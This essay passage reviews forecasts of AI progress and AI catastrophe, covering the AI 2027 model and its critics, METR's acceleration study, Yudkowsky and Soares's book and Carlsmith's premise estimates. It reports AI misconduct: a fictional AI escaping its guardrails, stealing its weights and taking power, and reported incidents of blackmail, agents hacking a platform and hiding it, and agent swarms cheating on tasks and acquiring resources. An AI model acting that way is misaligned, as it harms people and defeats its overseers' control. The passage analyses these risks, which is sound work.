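In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, and the superexponential curve was one of its main targets. If AI had started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a 60-billion-fold cut, it would need about 36 more doublings. Those doublings would add more than 13 years on the exponential curve but only about 8 months on the superexponential one. The superexponential forecast is therefore determined mostly by something other than AI's present ability.

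titotal also pointed out that the 10 percent figure was the same in every run, as was the starting horizon. This affects how to read the smooth, wide distribution that the simulation produced. Its width reflects only the inputs that the modelers allowed to vary. In 90 percent of Lifland's superexponential runs the first doubling took 9 months or less, so the curve alone reached infinity within 90 months, by September 2032. Those runs carried 45 percent of the weight. About 40 percent of his probability therefore had to fall before then, give or take the months he added for making the AI cheap and fast, however difficult a superhuman coder's job turned out to be. His range of one month to 1,200 years looks like great humility about that difficulty, but in those runs it made little difference.

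The superexponential version of the model also fitted data from before 2025 poorly, though a curve that describes growth after 2025 should somewhat resemble growth before it. Far enough back, the model had AI slowing research down, which implies that programmers in 2022 would have worked faster without it. titotal drew six defensible curves from the same data, with dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from within a year to never.

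The benchmarks-and-gaps method had a similar weakness. The supplement shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which reaches the level of the best humans in 2026. The simulation instead used date ranges that the forecasters chose by judgment, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A reader who saw the curve could easily think the forecast depended more on the data than it did.

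### The reply

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They traced much of the model's poor fit to the past to a bug. They had meant the research speed added by AI to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5, which makes the total speed multiplier 1.87 at the halfway point. In the code, the total multiplier itself grew by a constant factor, from 1.1 to 8.5, which makes it 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast nine months later and greatly improved the superexponential curve's fit to the past. They admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not run the test before publishing.

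Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted a revision in May 2025. Together, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The forecasters regard this as normal for a young field, and 30 percent is still a substantial chance. But the change was large, and it came almost entirely from fixing the model rather than from news about AI.

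The largest single change in May, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Letting the 10 percent figure vary, which addressed titotal's most striking complaint, moved the median by only one month, as Lifland and Jurkovic record in their appendix. Still, varying a number around the same central value mostly stretches the tails of a forecast. The choice of central value matters much more, and Lifland and Jurkovic had little evidence for theirs.

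They defended the curve, and now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 percent. Their main argument rests on the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long people take. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if AI ever reaches that point, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than any exponential. They add that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. They answer the objection about nanoseconds by saying that a less capable AI would also take longer over each doubling, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

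That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example. The argument from infinite horizons is also sound, but it only establishes how the curve ends, and a forecast for 2027 depends on when the curve starts to bend. For that, Lifland had only his intuition about how much harder some doublings are than others, which he wrote down without looking at what his answers implied. They implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less effort than the last when he compared hours with weeks, and about 30 percent less when he compared weeks with years. No single rate fits both, and he concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

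Outside evidence partly supports the authors. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several types of curve to past data and tested each on data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including time horizons. But the cause seemed to be the arrival of models trained to reason step by step, which could be a single jump to a faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

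titotal's broader objection was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little behind it. Lifland replied that they cannot avoid some forecast. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on whether AGI will arrive before the degree pays off, even if they refuse to put a number on it, and he thinks a flawed model plus intuition beats intuition alone. I­t is a good argument for building the model. It is a weaker defense of how the team presented it, and in December 2025 they added a notice to the forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

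### Grading the first year

The scenario made many checkable predictions. In February 2026, two of its authors graded those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, where 100 percent means on schedule. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it at about 75 percent.

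The individual results were uneven:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 percent to 85 by mid-2025. It reached 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- Time horizons grew at 104 percent of the pace of a typical model run that matched the story, but at only 66 percent of the pace of the curve on the *AI 2027* website.

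The website's curve was a simplified illustration rather than output from the model, and a coding error made it steeper in 2025 than its caption implied. The time-horizon forecast was therefore either on schedule or about 50 percent too fast, depending on which of AI 2027's two curves a reader takes as the prediction.

AI also sped up research less than it did in the scenario. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, an author attributes this partly to a starting estimate that was too high. After publication, a METR study suggested that AI tools had been slowing some programmers down, so the team lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

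The authors graded their own work, and the result depends on how they averaged the grades. The pace was 58 to 66 percent when averaged by category, while across individual predictions the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. More importantly, no scoring rule applies to a pace, because it is not a probability. The authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, so they should have expected the world to lag behind it. A pace of 65 or 75 percent fits their April 2025 views quite well. Even FutureSearch, the most cautious of the original forecasters, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

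### Medians that moved both ways

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the team assumed AI would help less with research before then. The new milestone was the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

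Within three months the forecasts were moving back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because the new model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

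By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer relied on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that method, namely that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation and that people disagree sharply about the superexponential curve. titotal had made much the same criticisms a year earlier. The update's preferred replacement was "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and set the threshold for the Automated Coder at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method is simpler than the time-horizon model, and a reader can check it on paper. Its weak point is the data, because it relies on surveys in which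 AI company employees estimate their own speed-up.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The two milestones differ somewhat, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the rest. The August forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

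Changing a forecast is not a fault in itself. Forecasters who can predict that their median will keep moving later should move it now, so honest revisions should go in both directions, as these did. But Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years between January and August 2026, a large change for a median that was never more than four years away. That makes it a poor basis for any plan that depends on the exact year. His 80 percent range in August, from January 2027 to April 2030, is a better guide to what he believed. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

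### The surprise of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to the biggest revision. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

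Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That figure is roughly the baseline of 1 plus 80 percent of an extra 0.9, or about 0.7. They estimated that this put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, on the same kind of measure that had lagged behind the scenario in the February grading.

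In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 below 4 percent. If METR's estimate is right, the logarithmic penalty for that forecast is at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50 percent. The miss would matter because the speed-up drives the whole forecast, and the December 2025 model had moved its dates later largely by assuming a smaller speed-up. But one miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is overconfident, because some 4 percent events will happen when a model makes many predictions.

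The April 2025 model overestimated the speed of AI progress, partly because of a bug, and its replacement apparently underestimated it. The faulty model's median of August 2027 may even turn out to be closer to the truth than the corrected model's median of November 2029, but that would be luck rather than evidence that the faulty model's method was sound.

After METR's report, all the update's authors thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define it as AI that a company would rather have alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

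Part of the new forecast comes from filtering the old model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date among those runs was February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 runs in 100 had reached that speed-up, and the authors could not settle on why the model had been wrong, so it is risky to rely on the runs that remain. The conclusion does not depend on those runs alone, because the authors' simpler extrapolations do not use them and mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

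The estimate of 1.7 is also uncertain, and it describes only one company. METR considered a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace unsurprising, which implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.6 if AI's share of the acceleration is 80 percent. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several readings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also found the report alarming but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

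### What a record on AI progress can't test

By late 2026, *AI 2027* had a respectable record on the pace of AI. It presented very fast progress as a serious possibility when many people did not, and its broad picture held up better than the model behind it. Its record on pace is not, by itself, a reason to believe the rest of the story, in which AI deceives its makers and then kills nearly everyone.

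The AI 2027 predictions that have been graded concern test scores, revenue, computing power and the usefulness of AI agents. None of them required AI to form lasting goals of its own, coordinate against its developers or take power from a government, so someone who thought advanced AI would be easy to control could have made all of them and received the same grade.

Better evidence about when superintelligence will arrive affects the estimated chance of a disaster by a given year. Suppose someone sees a 30 percent chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030, and a 20 percent chance of takeover if it does. That makes the chance of a takeover by that route 6 percent. If news like METR's raises the 30 percent to 70, the result rises to 14 percent, although they have learned nothing about whether AI would try to take over. They might reasonably raise the 20 percent too, because a faster arrival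 leaves less time for safety work. Lifland and colleagues make that case when they warn that companies "are not on track" to align a superhuman AI researcher. METR's measurement of how fast AI is improving cannot show whether they are right.

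## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: certain of the end, not of the path

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put dates on their story and gave it two endings. In their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people, but they are almost certain that it would. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and Soares is its president.

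### The claim and its conditions

The book's title shortens a longer claim, quoted by Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*: "If any company or group, anywhere on the planet ..."

The claim has no date, and it leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence. Someone could accept it and still expect humanity to survive because governments stop the research or because scientists come to understand AI far better before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning to stop the research through a treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips.

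Critics sometimes omit the condition "if anyone builds it." The review *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in Reason magazine, says the authors believe that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. The authors do expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually if nothing changes. But in October 2026 Soares said of the disaster, "I don't think it's inevitable," according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

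Soares and Yudkowsky have also given unconditional odds. In the same interview, Soares put the chance at "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". If he thinks only superintelligence could end things that soon, he must think someone will probably build it within ten years. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. The remaining half a percentage point has to cover every other outcome, including a treaty, a safe design, a failed takeover, and Roose dying of cancer or in a car crash. The figure is hard to take as a considered estimate, and it goes well beyond the book's conditional claim.

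### The story of Sable

Part II of the book is a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable, which a company named Galvanic has just finished training. Sable can reason in raw numerical vectors instead of words. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes on a video retelling, lists this among the abilities that the best models at the time lacked. Galvanic gives Sable a large batch of math problems, and it is able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics at that point. Sable gets around its safety guardrails, steals its own weights and runs an unmonitored copy of itself. The copy gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic that lasts for years. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic self-copying factories, covers the Earth with power plants and sends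 probes into space.

A real AI now has one of the abilities that Sable starts with. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This makes the opening of the story look less far-fetched than it did in 2025, but skill at mathematics is not evidence that an AI would want to escape.

On the book's website, under *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a few choices, each plausible alone, are enough to make any one path very unlikely. This applies the conjunction rule to their own story. In another note, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they chose the near future because it made the story easier to write. They also sketch other openings. Someone might give AI a much better long-term memory, or progress might stall for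 years until a new algorithm arrives. AI might also spread slowly through the economy until, one ordinary day, it becomes able to push people aside.

Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made the story less realistic. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would sound absurd in fiction, as an account of social media and obesity would have sounded in 1925 to someone who had never seen a refrigerator. They also chose an unusually slow plot. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped most of its first two chapters, but they thought readers would find that version less believable.

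Yudkowsky and Soares know that the danger feels more real to some people once they picture a particular path, but they write that the arguments in Part I "ultimately carry the case". A reader who finishes the book more worried because of the Sable scenario is therefore responding to the part that Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on as evidence.

### How unlikely routes add up

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls a prediction an "easy call" when almost every path leads to the same endpoint. Soares compares this to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. Soares is sure he would lose, but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate. Any particular sequence of moves is extremely unlikely, but nearly all possible sequences end with Soares losing.

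The chances of mutually exclusive routes add up, so a thousand routes at 0.05 percent each would make the disaster 50 percent likely. Ruling out Sable's route would lower that only to 49.95 percent.

But every route in the book depends on the same three premises: someone builds superintelligence, its goals diverge from ours, and it is able to defeat us. If S stands for all three being true, and R₁ to Rₙ are the separate routes, then:

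P(end) = P(S) × [P(R₁ given S) + … + P(Rₙ given S)]

The sum in brackets can't exceed 1, because the routes exclude one another. The total therefore can't exceed P(S), however many routes there are.

Suppose someone gives the first premise a 75 percent chance, the second 80 percent if the first is true, and the third 50 percent if the first two are true. The chance that all three are true is then 30 percent. This person can't also give a thousand separate routes a 0.05 percent chance each, because every route requires all three premises and the routes' chances add up to 50 percent. Either some of the routes overlap, or the estimates for them are too high, or 30 percent is too low for the premises. If 30 percent is right, a thousand separate routes can average at most 0.03 percent each.

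The sum works if 0.05 percent is instead the chance of each route once the premises are true.

| Number of routes | Chance of disaster if the premises are true | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 30% |

After 2,000 routes there is no probability left to hand out, so anyone who thinks of another must lower the estimates for the rest.

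The book's claim is conditional on the first premise, which raises the limit in this example from 30 to 40 percent. To be 95 percent sure that everyone would die, a person must be at least 95 percent sure that the AI's goals would diverge and at least 95 percent sure that it could win, and more takeover scenarios can't provide that confidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise can expose hidden assumptions, but it can't show that survival is unlikely. A detailed story of survival will be about as improbable as the book's story about Sable, because each added detail lowers a story's probability, but survival, like extinction, could happen in many ways.

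The sum also doesn't account for an AI's ability to choose among the routes. If every biology lab tightened its security, some of the pandemic risk would shift to other kinds of attack. When asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, Soares said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips, which would affect every route at once.

### Does the chess comparison hold?

People are confident that Carlsen would beat an amateur because they have seen what happens in such games. The Elo rating system turns past results into predictions. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score this share of the available points:

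1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

That is about 9 percent for a player 400 points weaker and about 1 percent for one 800 points weaker. Anyone can check the formula against many recorded games, so near-certainty about a mismatch can be well calibrated. There are no recorded contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The comparison shows that someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing the route, but it gives no reason to be sure that humanity would lose.

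Comparing a takeover to chess also assumes two of the three premises, because in chess the game has already begun and the opponent is trying to win. That leaves only the question of who would win, and chess players start with equal forces. Carlsen would lose to a decent club player if he had to start without his queen and both rooks. Humanity would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switches. Kraus similarly argues that intelligence is not the same as power. People could make a takeover harder at each obstacle that Sable gets past, for example by having cheap AI models constantly check a more powerful model's memory and messages for signs of scheming.

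Yudkowsky and Soares think the gap in ability would be too wide for a head start to matter. They compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. But the modern military already has its weapons, and a superintelligence would have to invent and build its own, starting in a world that people run. No one knows how long that would take. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the superintelligence to learn most of what it needs from existing data and simulations. Kraus doubts that inventing microscopic factories would be so easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

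The book itself uses chess differently, describing the chess engine Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. The book argues that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a machine can't have goals. But Stockfish pursues the goal its designers chose, so it doesn't show that an AI's goals would diverge from ours.

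### The fight over the premises

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports that premise mostly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored people who survived and reproduced, yet people ended up craving ice cream. Training an AI to be helpful might likewise leave it with strange goals that nobody intended, and few such goals would give it a reason to keep people alive.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. Evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, while AI training adjusts every number in the model directly. They think raising a child is a closer match. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely agree. The three work on AI and note that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world,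 so they are not neutral, but the difference they describe is real. It weakens the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't show that training gives AI the goals its developers want.

Barnett and colleagues also object that the book has almost no experimental evidence. Its online supplement lists six examples of AI behaving badly, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices, which makes them poor evidence for alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behavior, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office.

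The cookie example has the same weakness as the chess one. People trust their coworkers' baking because they have long experience with coworkers, but nobody has experience with an AI that could defeat humanity.

The charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is only partly fair. If someone builds a superintelligence with today's methods and people are still around decades later, the book's claim will have been wrong, though nobody would be left to confirm it if it were right. But Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for predictions about earlier systems. Had each side stated in advance how often more capable models would deceive their developers, we could have used a scoring rule to compare their accuracy. Without such forecasts, people can use either "alien drives" or "human drives" to explain the same incidents afterward.

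Several serious incidents have happened since that exchange. Gioino reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that many tried to hide what they had done. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), describes swarms of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of what their agents do, and they should raise the estimated chance that AI goals will diverge from ours. They are much weaker evidence that AI would want everyone dead.

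The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from such incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to win, because there would be no second attempt. They think that relying on tests of weaker models is like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between AIs that are too weak to win and AIs that are strong enough. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world, and they argue that AI systems will pass through the same intermediate stage. Companies made language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

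Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an analogy. If people tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because the adults would roast their captors anyway. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would behave, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on the analogy. An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it could win, so a long run of good behavior might be misleading. Slow progress would give developers more chances to discover the bad goals, but it wouldn't guarantee that they did.

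Kraus also finds the story's world implausibly passive. Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and nobody suspects AI during years of plague. The real world was more alert, though not by a comfortable margin. The agents' role in the Hugging Face attack became public within weeks. But according to the anniversary post, agents had been breaking loose inside OpenAI since May, the company disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the trouble was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

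These criticisms are good reasons to be less than 95 percent sure of each premise, but they don't justify giving the premises almost no chance of being true. Kraus doesn't dismiss the premises either, warning that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

### Other ways to die

AI could also cause extinction without meeting all three premises. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They illustrate each of their five categories with a short story:

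- **No one:** Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy. Solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve.
- **States:** Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and a small clash escalates into a world war.
- **Institutions:** Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a virus and tries to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.
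- **Individuals:** Terrorists rehearse killing everyone in a simulated world until the plan works.
- **AI itself:** A social media AI uses a bag of cash to get an employee to steal the code of a more general system. The two take over, and the machines eventually use people as raw material.

The categories cover every case, and an event that fits more than one goes in the first that matches. Their probabilities would therefore add up to the total chance of omnicide, unlike those of a collection of scenarios, which can overlap or leave cases out. But Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and a complete list of categories is no evidence that any of them is likely.

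The stories about states, institutions and individuals don't need a superintelligence with goals of its own, so the 30 percent limit in the earlier example doesn't apply to them. If they had a separate 3 percent chance, the limit on the total would rise to 33 percent. A person can therefore reject the book's argument and still worry about extinction from AI. But these stories are least developed at the last step, from a terrible war or plague to the death of nearly everyone. In the one about robotics companies, "most humans die", which may not meet the paper's definition.

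Critch and Tsimerman wrote the stories for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask, "But how?" The stories answer that question well, but spelling out the possibilities may by itself make extinction seem more likely. Longer lists of diagnoses had a similar effect on doctors in a study by Redelmeier and colleagues.

### A mathematician reads the book

Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. He asked Timothy Gowers, who won the same medal in 1998, to advise his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted partly because "I don't really know how much I ought to be worried about it". He had put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book because he feared it would give him new moral duties.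 Once he started it, he finished it within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected.

Gowers describes the debate as layers, starting with the first objections that come to mind, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. In a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now places his arguments from that time in the first layer. The book's account of Stockfish is a second-layer reply. A third-layer response might be that Stockfish wants nothing beyond the chessboard, and a fourth that companies are now building agents to pursue goals across many kinds of work. Someone who stops after any one layer can easily end up too confident.

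Gowers calls himself "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position, and he hopes only to get readers past the first layer. He still thinks the work is worth doing. If mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he reasons, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. That figure is the same whether the chance starts at 5 percent or 95, but it depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody knows how to measure any more than the starting chance.

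## Multiplying the steps: Carlsmith's six premises and a 0.4 percent estimate

Gowers could work out what a small cut in extinction risk would be worth, but not how large the risk is. One way to estimate it is to list the things that must happen before a disaster, give each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Two well-known estimates use this method. One gives about a 5 percent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by seizing power by 2070. The other gives a 0.4 percent chance that, by 2043, AI will do nearly all human work for what human workers cost. Critics of both think the method itself pushes the answer down.

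### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned a probability to each premise of an argument predicting catastrophe from AI. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. He cared more about helping people disagree productively than about the final number. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

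| Premise (by 2070) | Chance, given the premises above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
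| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so his last premise doesn't require anyone to die. He gave the third premise only a 40 percent probability, partly because training an AI hard against observable power-seeking might work well. He also expected smaller failures to serve as warnings before one caused a trillion dollars in damage. That much damage would be only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the defeat of humanity.

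Carlsmith said his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used low and then high figures for the premises, the total went from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Twelve outside reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent.

In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to above 10 percent. His note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises, but doubling the fifth from 40 to 80 percent would have been enough. He had told one reviewer that he was considering revising that figure, because scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage and those with total disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed.

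Events since then would raise the figure too. Companies now build AI agents as fast as they can, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, so the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9 percent, an increase that comes entirely from AI arriving sooner. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, without a deadline.

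### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. At those odds he would have had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75 percent.

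Yudkowsky used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to warn against such estimates. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver's 2 percent may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump's success surprised many people. The 25 percent for the last two stages is harder to defend, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, which should raise his chances in the remaining two. Silver certainly knew this, but it is hard to revise an estimate enough in response to a surprise you are only imagining.

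People also hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, and the effect of this grows with the number of steps.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

A skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps to the argument for it. Six steps at 90 percent each multiply to only 53 percent. To reach 95 percent after six steps, a forecaster has to average more than 99 percent on each, and anyone who has read about overconfidence will be reluctant to assign probabilities that high.

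Yudkowsky also complains that forecasters treat optional steps as required. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his own total a lower bound. Somebody might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He added a percentage point or two for such cases.

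Lifland, who reviewed Carlsmith's work before co-writing *AI 2027*, thought the premises drew attention to whether a single AI system would go wrong, while safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that goes wrong. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 65 percent.

Yudkowsky recommends giving up this style of reasoning altogether, which goes too far. The rule behind it is exact:

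P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the answer is wrong, at least one of the inputs is wrong, or the event can happen without A, B and C. The blog post *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people often make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply through a chain of independent events. Readers of detailed stories are prone to this, and listing the steps with a probability for each is a good way to avoid it.

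### When steps share a cause

Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and you think each is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of happening. On average, each has a 50 percent chance. If your two uncertainties are unrelated, the chance of both steps is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. But perhaps both depend on the same unknown, such as how hard AI is to control, so that either both chances are 10 percent or both are 90 percent. The answer is then:

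0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41

The chance of both steps happening has risen from 25 percent to 41 percent, although each step on its own is still 50 percent likely. Conditioning gives the same result. If the first step happens, you can be 90 percent sure that you live in the dangerous world, so the chance of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. The first step has a 50 percent chance, and half of 82 percent is 41 percent. A forecaster who still gave the second step 50 percent would be ignoring the evidence from the first.

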